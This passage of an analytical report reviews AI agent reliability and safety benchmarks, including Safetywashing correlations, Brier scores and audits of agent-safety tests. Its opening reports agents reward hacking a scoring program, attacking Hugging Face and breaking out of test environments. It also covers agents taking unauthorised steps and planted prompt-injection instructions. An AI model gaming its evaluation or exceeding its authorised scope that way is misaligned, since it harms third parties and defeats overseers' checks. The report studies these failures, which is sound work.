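For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent several days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the investigators conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how the scoring program worked. The agents seem to have been more motivated to trick the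 program than to find legitimate solutions, and many were already very confident that their task was impossible.

The investigators worked quickly and worded their conclusion about motive cautiously, but the agents' behavior supports it. Random slips would not have led hundreds of agents to the same target. But the agents were in contact with one another, so they can't count as 700 independent examples of the same choice. They seem to have been pursuing a good score, which makes this a case of reward hacking, the problem that Hägele and colleagues expect to matter more as models improve. Making fewer errors would not have stopped these agents and might have helped them. If they had reported that the task was impossible and stopped, they would have done no damage.

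CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the intrusion had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Early, visible misbehaviour gives developers a chance to correct an agent before it does serious harm, but only if they respond to it.

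In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. All these agents were working on hacking tasks, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would go as far.

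The problem also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision suggests that a developer can judge a model capable enough to sell but too unreliable at staying within its scope to release.

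### Finishing the task and staying within authority

An agent may reliably finish its tasks without reliably staying within what its user authorised. Suppose an agent finishes 60 tasks out of 100 and stops on the other 40 because each requires a step the agent isn't permitted to take. A new version finishes 90, but on 30 of them it takes the forbidden step. A benchmark that checks only the final result would count those 30 as successes, so the measured success rate would rise from 60% to 90%.

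Pan and colleagues cite experiments that found something similar in teams of agents. In some teams where a central agent delegates work, adding layers of delegation increased the number of authorisation violations even when it helped the team complete more tasks. Pan and colleagues therefore classify failures to follow checks and stopping rules separately from actions the agent is not authorised to take.

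Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks on which an agent breaks none of a set of constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data. Another language model judges whether the agent broke any. They then multiply the rate of violations by their average severity to measure risk, and subtract that from 1 to get a score. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits only minor violations on 4% of them. Because rare disasters may barely lower this average-based score, they leave it out of their overall reliability figure and treat any decline in it as a separate warning. The overall figure can therefore rise while violations become more common, so a buyer needs to look at both the figure and the score. Their measurements also exclude value alignment and deliberate attacks on the agent, so even a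 perfect compliance score would not show that an agent has acceptable goals.

Developers can enforce some limits from outside the model. Pan and colleagues advise them to define an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to trust the agent no more than an unknown program. The limits should be permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. The OpenAI agents got around controls of this kind, so developers also need agents that stop at a limit even when they could get past it and finish the task.

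## Why many safety benchmarks track general capability

Developers usually support claims that a new model is safer than the last one with scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. A higher score may mean that the developers improved the tested property in particular, or that the new model is better at answering questions of every kind. If safety scores mostly rise along with capability, developers cannot use a better score to show that a project such as reducing hallucinations is safety work.

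*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much safety and general capability overlap. It looked for differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what rising capability would bring alone. For most topics, Ren and colleagues listed the usual arguments for and against treating the topic as a separate safety problem, and found that both sides could sound convincing. For example, critics of truthfulness research say that "truthful" is another word for accurate, while supporters reply that an AI must also be honest, meaning that its statements match what it believes. Ren and colleagues thought that only data could settle such disputes.

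### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common-sense inference). They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

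They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one capability score per model. The score is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, known as the first principal component. If *B* is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the models' scores are *B* · PC₁. Models that did well on one capability benchmark tended to do well on the others, so this score is a fair summary of how capable each model was.

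The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table because the benchmarks were closely correlated. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.675, and if every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variance, or about 70%. For 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, the first component accounted for 78.3%.

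Finally, they ran the same chat models on each safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. A Spearman correlation compares only the models' rankings on the two scores. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

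The table gives an example with five of the models. The capability scores are real, but the two safety scores are invented. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness quiz (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 (1) | 62% (1) | 55% (3) |
| Falcon 180B Chat | 2.59 (2) | 50% (3) | 40% (5) |
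| Llama-2 70B Chat | 1.21 (3) | 54% (2) | 80% (2) |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 (4) | 41% (4) | 85% (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 (5) | 30% (5) | 45% (4) |

For five models without ties, the correlation is 1 − Σ*d*²/20, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness quiz, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so the correlation is 90%. On the jailbreak test, the differences are 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 24, so the correlation is −20%. A company that replaced Llama-2 7B with Llama-3 70B would improve its truthfulness score by 21 points without working on truthfulness, but its jailbreak score would fall by 30 points.

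To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests that people already accept as measuring similar things. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Correlations between the capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The researchers reasoned that a safety benchmark with a correlation in that range is hard to tell apart from another capability benchmark. They called correlations below 40% low.

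They also calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, for the 21 of 26 chat models that had compute estimates. For most of the benchmarks that tracked capability, the correlation with compute was within a few points of the correlation with capability, so a developer could expect to raise those scores just by training a larger model on more data.

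### Which benchmarks tracked capability

The table gives results for chat models released up to early 2024. Models have changed a lot since then, so these figures are best treated as historical.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
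| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| IFEval | Following simple instructions that a program can check | 58% |
| RMS calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to rules that a user tries to get around | 16% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite a jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
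| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81% to −88% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, not with the capability score. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks measure something closely tied to general capability. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the study, had helped create both ETHICS, where scores rose with capability, and WMDP, where they fell.

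Similar-sounding topics gave opposite results. AdvGLUE, a language test that adds typos, paraphrases and misleading sentences to ordinary questions, had a 65.5% correlation with capability. The ordinary questions it was based on had a slightly lower correlation, 61.7%, so making them adversarial did not make the test any more distinct from capability. People defend robustness research by saying that it concerns rare, difficult inputs instead of average ones, but this argument applies as much to AdvGLUE as to jailbreaks.

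ETHICS also differs from the sycophancy test in that it measures whether a model can recognise what is right, rather than how the model behaves. A model can know the right answer and still tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

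Hallucination tests, which bear most directly on reliability, gave mixed results. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up statements, had a 57% correlation with capability overall, but 18% for question answering and 89% for dialogue. In another version of TruthfulQA, models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged them. The correlation was 33% when the score depended only on truth and 73% when answers also had to be informative. The reply "I have no comment" contains nothing false, so it scores well on truth alone but badly when answers must also be informative. A hallucination test's correlation with capability can therefore depend on how the test scores abstaining, which Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to reconsider.

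WMDP is also strongly correlated with capability, though its figures are negative, since a correlation of −88% is as strong as one of 88%. It consists of knowledge questions, and more capable models answer more of them correctly, which Ren and colleagues count as less safe. A developer can't present a larger model as progress on this test, but could get a better score by using a weaker one. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that anyone removed dangerous knowledge while keeping the model otherwise just as useful.

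### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which matters for agents that have to decide when to ask a person. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Ren and colleagues reversed the score so that higher meant better, and found that on MMLU it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. RMS calibration error, another measure of calibration, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

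The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two terms. If *c* is the confidence a model states and *a*(*c*) is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, then:

Brier score = average of (*a*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))

The first part, the calibration term, is zero if the model's confidence exactly matches how often it is right. The square root of this term is the RMS calibration error. The second part, the refinement term, depends only on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

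| Model | Stated confidence | Answers right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong and well calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong and overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model assigns 100% confidence to its answers and is wrong one time in ten, yet its Brier score is much better than that of the weak model, whose confidence matches its accuracy. RMS calibration error ranks them the other way round, at 10 points for the overconfident model and zero for the weak one. When models differ a lot in accuracy, the refinement term largely determines the order of their Brier scores. Image recognition models showed the same pattern, with a 98.5% correlation between Brier score and accuracy, compared with 15.2% between RMS calibration error and accuracy.

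On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, however, the correlation between RMS calibration error and accuracy was 48%, above the 40% line. The correlation fell to −7% after the researchers applied temperature tuning, a simple adjustment that makes all of a model's confidence levels more or less extreme.

Leaving out the refinement term, the part of the Brier score that tracks capability, also discards some of what makes confidence useful for safety. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. A second model has the same accuracy but states 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the rest, and is right exactly that often in each group. Both have zero calibration error, but only the second model's confidence helps a reviewer decide which answers to check. The refinement term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. An agent that asks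 for help only when it is unsure also needs this ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation across models does not show what a particular technique does to one model. Suppose a new technique helps models avoid common misconceptions without making them more capable, and it adds ten points to all five scores on the truthfulness quiz above. The ranking stays the same, so the correlation is still 90%. The quiz would still look like a capability test, even though the gain in truthfulness had nothing to do with capability.

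Ren and colleagues partly accept this objection. They write that the Brier score may measure calibration well when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but misleads when they compare different models. But they do not trust researchers and companies to keep the model fixed. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used scores that controlled for a model's general ability, and later researchers moved towards scores that did not. Once a safety score becomes popular, they argue, developers will be under strong pressure to raise it by making the model more capable. They would rather have benchmarks control for general ability by design, for example by using RMS calibration error.

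The history of BBQ, a test of social bias, supports their distrust. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text does not say. Others can be answered from the text, and BBQ's creators included these only for comparison. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a −37% correlation with capability, while scores on the comparison questions had a 77% correlation. Google still reported the comparison score as a safety result for its Gemma models. However, Ren and colleagues also mention that researchers who study how models detect unfamiliar inputs commonly hold the model fixed, so such a norm can survive.

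Their reply is persuasive about what companies advertise, because a company usually compares its new model with an older and weaker one, but it is less persuasive about research. If a team takes one model, makes it hallucinate less and finds its capability scores unchanged, the correlation across 26 other models is no reason to doubt the result.

A property that improves with capability can still be a safety property. If models send fewer refunds to strangers because they are more capable, customers still lose less money. Ren and colleagues do not deny this. They say that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and tracks capability closely, the property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain. They base this on the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods designed for a fixed amount of computing power tend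 to do worse than methods that make use of more. Shah and colleagues make a similar argument, that greater capability will fix most mistakes.

However, a high correlation shows only that more capable models tend to be safer. Suppose five airline agents, from the least to the most capable, send 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of refunds to the wrong person. The correlation between capability and safety is 100%, but the best agent still misdirects one refund in 100. An airline that needs a rate of one in 10,000 can't tell from the correlation whether the next model will reach it, or whether any will. Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply scores rise with capability, but that slope may not hold for future models.

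An improvement in one property also doesn't mean that overall risk falls. The WMDP results suggest that models that avoid more misconceptions also contain more knowledge about weapons. Ren and colleagues use this to reject the idea that capability is a "rising tide that lifts all boats".

Ren and colleagues' criticism of research on scalable oversight, one of the five problems named in *Concrete Problems*, depends partly on how researchers use the tests. Their evidence comes from QuALITY and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which models' scores have a 78% correlation with general capability. GPQA's questions were written to be difficult so that they could be used in experiments where people try to get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment can compare people's accuracy with and without a new method of supervision. A model's own score on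 GPQA doesn't measure whether the method helps, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. Ren and colleagues reply that much of the work published as scalable oversight has in practice aimed at better scores on mathematics and question answering.

### What a low correlation can hide

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero, and it would be useless. When Ren and colleagues found low correlations for three bias tests, they concluded only that improvement on those tests probably comes from something other than capability.

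Saturation can lower a correlation in the same way. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate reliably, so their ranking depends on small chance differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. As models' scores bunch together near the top of a safety benchmark, its correlation with capability may fall even though what it tests hasn't changed.

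The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 26 chat models. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to nearly 70%, and one of 81% would have an interval from about 60% to 90%. The true uncertainty is larger because the models were not independent: eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The high correlations are still clearly high, but a benchmark measured at 35% may not differ from one measured at 45%.

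The correlation also depends on which models are tested. On the test with jailbreaks written by people, it was −31% for chat models and −79% for base models. Base models have generally had no training in refusing requests, so the more capable ones comply better. Developers had weakened this link between capability and compliance in chat models by training them to refuse. A correlation therefore reflects what developers have chosen to work on as well as what the benchmark tests. If they train their strongest models hardest to resist jailbreaks, the correlation could become positive, and successful safety work would then make resistance to jailbreaks look like a capability. This is one reason why it is important to reassess benchmarks regularly as training methods change, as Ren and colleagues advise.

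### How safetywashing happens

Ren and colleagues describe safetywashing as something that can happen with or without any intention to mislead. They identify three causes:

- Readers assume that work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is about safety, even if the same paper under other names would pass as capability research.
- Companies under pressure from the public or regulators report whichever safety scores have risen, and those that track capability rise with every new model.
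- Researchers describe capability work in terms of safety because they hope to win grants.

All three could apply to reliability research, where a claim of greater safety may be partly true. Ren and colleagues show that many benchmarks make safetywashing easy, but they don't measure how often it happens or how much money it diverts. Most of their examples are misleading measures rather than proven deception.

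"Safetywashing" recommends that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with general capability, and that they design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. It also recommends that developers claim a model is safer only if its safety has improved more than its gain in capability would predict.

### When benchmarks with the same label disagree

By September 2026, researchers had newer and more extensive evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek V4-flash, all much newer than those in the 2024 study, though not the strongest available today. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose answer format had distorted the scores, leaving 48.

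Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark with a general capability score. Desai and colleagues instead grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared them with one another. If the benchmarks in a group measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should be closer to one another than to those from other groups.

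The capability benchmarks correlated well within their groups, but often just as well across them, so reasoning and knowledge benchmarks seemed to measure much the same thing. Safety benchmarks were often poorly correlated within a group. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had stronger correlations with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. Some of the correlations with capability were negative, as they had been for WMDP in 2024.

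To check this in more detail, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the individual answers for a pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, first assuming that both benchmarks measured a single ability and then that each measured its own. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities raised the score by an average of only 0.012 for two benchmarks in the same capability group, 0.032 for two in the same safety group, and 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark. A model's answers to ethics questions therefore fitted a single general ability about as well as its answers to two capability tests did.

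This makes it risky to say that a whole area of safety does or does not track capability. In 2024, bias scores appeared to correlate weakly with capability, but a different choice of bias tests could have changed that result. One question in BBQ, for example, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They add that it is often the only bias score companies report for new commercial models, a practice Ren and colleagues had criticized two years earlier.

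Benchmarks in which a language model judged written answers also tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than measuring the same concept did. This may help explain the 2024 results, because many of the benchmarks that tracked capability, such as TruthfulQA and QuALITY, had fixed right answers, while the jailbreak tests used written replies. But format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses written replies judged by a language model, and it had a 79% correlation with capability.

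Refusal benchmarks also show that a test can be distinct from capability and still not be enough by itself. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so a developer needs to test both kinds of request to know whether a model has become better at telling them apart.

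Refusal training also complicates WMDP results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions that Desai and colleagues used, and they counted each refusal as wrong, so the model could score no more than 33%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The score makes a capable model look ignorant, even though it may know many of the answers it refused to give. That difference matters for misuse, because someone might find a way around the refusals.

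Desai and colleagues caution that disagreement between benchmarks is not always a fault. Safety may depend on the task, the user and the setting, so two valid bias tests could measure different kinds of bias and rank models differently. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing the groups. Their results held when they analysed older and newer models separately, split at October 2024.

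### The gap between a safety score and harm

A benchmark whose scores don't track general capability may still be a poor measure of how much harm a model will do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks specified in advance, and 89% used a fixed dataset. Developers can prepare for such tests, and a good result does not rule out unexpected failures. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as only indicative.

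Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In terms of the total-harm formula, most benchmarks estimate how often a model does something wrong but leave out the size of the loss and how often the situation arises in real use. Yu and colleagues note that a set of prompts stands in for a harm, and a numerical score then stands in for the model's response. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

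One paper proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each kind of request is in real conversations. On an existing benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those involving sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05% and sexual content made up 5.93%. By this formula, the model would wrongly comply with a request about self-harm roughly once in 90,000 queries, and with one for sexual content roughly once in 110. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which does not match its formula.) These estimates leave out severity, and one harmful reply about self-harm may matter far more than many replies with sexual content.

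The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks tested a single exchange with a model. An agent may delete a database after dozens of reasonable steps, and a test that ends after one reply can't detect that.

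## Whether agent reliability and agent safety scores track capability

Most of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested in 2024 scored a chatbot's answers. Two studies from 2026 provide similar evidence about agents. Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of 15 models working as agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and compared the results with scores on general-knowledge tests. In both studies, some scores rise with capability and others hardly do, even when both kinds of score come from the same set of answers.

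### How the Princeton study scores an agent

The formula for outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is an agent's success rate on a task, treats success and failure alike. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts scores 0. Agents that succeed on 90% and 10% of their attempts both score 0.64, because 0.8² and (−0.8)² are equal.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes the consistency scores slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because it will sometimes get four or five identical results by luck. The preprint had a worse problem because its formula gave 0 to every task on which the five results were not all the same, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore out of date.

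Consistency also covers how the agent works. Suppose an airline agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and pays, but on the next run checks the policy before looking up the booking. It scores 1 for its mix of actions, which is the same in both runs, but only 0.33 for their order, because two of the three steps have changed place. Another measure falls as the agent's use of money and other resources varies more between runs. If its runs cost $1 on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and its other resource use varies proportionally as much, it scores about 0.61.

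Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under harder conditions by its normal success rate. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. They tested agents with failing tools, with data in an unfamiliar format, and with requests reworded to include the typos and abbreviations of real users.

After every task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and these ratings were used to measure predictability. Calibration compares the agent's confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. The predictability score depends only on the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. Because the agent rates itself only after finishing, the rating can help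 a person decide what to check, but it comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already paid.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, using the compliance and severity measures described earlier.

### What two years of new models changed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. They ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which mostly involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them.

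Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety scores for almost every agent. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so looks overconfident. Consistency scores did not reliably improve, because an agent that is marked wrong five times in a row is still consistent.

Over about 24 months, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they were hardly more consistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

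The settings may explain part of that result. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't allow this, so those ran at default settings. Some of the older, smaller models may therefore have picked their words less randomly than the reasoning models did.

Agents' ability to tell which tasks they will fail, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent can learn that it succeeds about 80% of the time without learning which tasks it will fail.

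Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with failed tools, but the test was mild. It interfered with 20% of calls, but in the published code, the program that injects the faults then retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Under that code, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent. Rewording the request separated the models better. On GAIA, it sharply lowered several models' success rates, perhaps because a small misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, whereas τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions.

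### How closely the scores follow accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. The scores on the Princeton tracker allow a rough check of that claim. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and accuracy on the same tasks, calculated for this report from the tracker's rounded figures for the 15 agents.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
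|---|---|
| Predictability (Brier score) | 90% |
| Overall reliability | 88% |
| Calibration | 85% |
| Compliance with rules | 84% |
| Outcome consistency | 57% |
| Robustness, all three tests | 50% |
| Discrimination | 42% |
| Mildness of violations | 39% |
| Robustness to rewording | 15% |

These figures are imprecise because they come from 15 agents. If the agents were independent, the true correlation could be between about 5% and 85% for outcome consistency, and between about 60% and 97% for overall reliability. Accuracy on the same tasks is also a narrower measure than the general capability score that Ren and colleagues used.

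The high figure for predictability fits their finding that the Brier score mostly tracks accuracy. Overconfidence strengthens this link. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy (on this scale, higher is better). The most accurate agent on the tracker comes close to this, with an accuracy of 80%, a Brier score of 0.81 and discrimination of 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. An agent that always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.75 whatever its accuracy, and nine of the 15 agents did worse.

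Calibration depends on accuracy in the same way. An agent that claims 90% confidence and succeeds 30% of the time is badly calibrated, and it can improve its calibration by succeeding more often without lowering its stated confidence. The best-calibrated agent beat the least accurate one by 57 points on calibration and 58 on accuracy, so much of the improvement in calibration could have come from accuracy rising toward stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for better calibration but cannot confirm this for commercial models. Ren and colleagues had found only a weak link between calibration error and accuracy on exam questions, so the strength of the link seems to depend on the task and on how researchers obtain the model's confidence.

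Predictability also accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability score between the most reliable agent (0.87) and the least reliable (0.69). Leaving predictability out of the score lowers the correlation between reliability and accuracy from 88% to about 65%.

Outcome consistency is less closely linked to capability, partly because of its formula. The least accurate agent succeeded on only 17% of tasks but had the fifth-best score, 0.80, because it failed consistently. An agent with 50% accuracy had the lowest score, 0.55. At high accuracy, however, the formula raises the minimum possible score. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%.

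A high correlation is consistent with the finding that reliability has improved slowly, because a correlation compares only the order of the agents. Between the least and most accurate agents, accuracy rises from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. These gains are hard to compare because accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, and robustness has little room to rise when most agents already score above 0.9. The claim that reliability lags behind capability is strongest for consistency and discrimination, which were well short of perfect and improved little.

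### Whether separate scores are worth having

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. They compare this to fairness, where a classifier that never errs treats every group equally, but researchers still measure fairness because real classifiers err. They expect agents to stay well short of perfection on realistic tests because researchers keep designing harder ones.

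Their main reply is that agents with equal accuracy can behave very differently, and the tracker's data support this. Two agents with accuracies of 47% and 44% had calibration scores of 0.77 and 0.59. Another agent, with 50% accuracy, scored 0.55 on outcome consistency and 0.99 on robustness, while one with 53% accuracy scored 0.73 and 0.85. Accuracy would be little help in choosing between those last two, and the separate scores would help a good deal. The overall score is less useful than the separate ones because it hides the fact that one agent is more consistent and the other more robust.

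This reply is compatible with their view that measuring reliability speeds up model development. They argue that developers need to know where and why agents fail before they can build more capable ones. Developers can learn something from a consistency score that they can't learn from accuracy, and use it to find and remove a fault that was lowering accuracy.

They do not think more of every property is always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be consistent but useless, and training a model to repeat itself might stop it from discovering better strategies. So even with perfect measurements, developers would still have to decide how much consistency a product needs.

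### Four safety benchmarks that measure different things

Wang and colleagues used the official code for four benchmarks to audit whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can rely on a single safety score. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each one is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions planted in the data it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out.

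The audit measured capability by averaging each model's standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. These questions test static knowledge and reasoning rather than tool use, so "capability" in the audit means something different from accuracy on the Princeton tasks.

They found a flaw in R-Judge's main score, F1, before comparing any models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527)). Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored 0.70 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

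The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge appears to track capability. The table gives correlations for 20 models, all calculated from the same answers.

| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Flagging unsafe records without too many false alarms | 76% | 62% |
| Balanced accuracy | Getting both safe and unsafe records right | 71% | 49% |
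| Recall | Flagging unsafe records | 40% | 32% |
| Specificity | Clearing safe records | 16% | 7% |

Specificity has the lowest correlations, but that does not make it the best measure of safety, because a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score and miss every danger. Balanced accuracy would give that model 0.5, the same as a model that called every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy tracks knowledge quite closely.

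InjecAgent and AgentHarm scores track knowledge less closely. The results that Wang and colleagues publish for 18 models imply correlations with GPQA of roughly 30% for InjecAgent and 10% for AgentHarm. On both benchmarks, an agent's lack of skill can affect its safety score. An agent gets a better AgentHarm score the less of the harmful task it completes, so one that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18. This score doesn't include refusals, so the result could reflect good judgement, poor skill or both.

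The same model produced usable output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items, and it resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those. Its score across all 300 items would be 12% if unusable outputs counted as successful attacks and 74% if they counted as safe. More capable models tended to produce more usable outputs, so the way unusable outputs are scored can make the benchmark appear to track capability more or less closely.

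### A trade-off that vanished with more models

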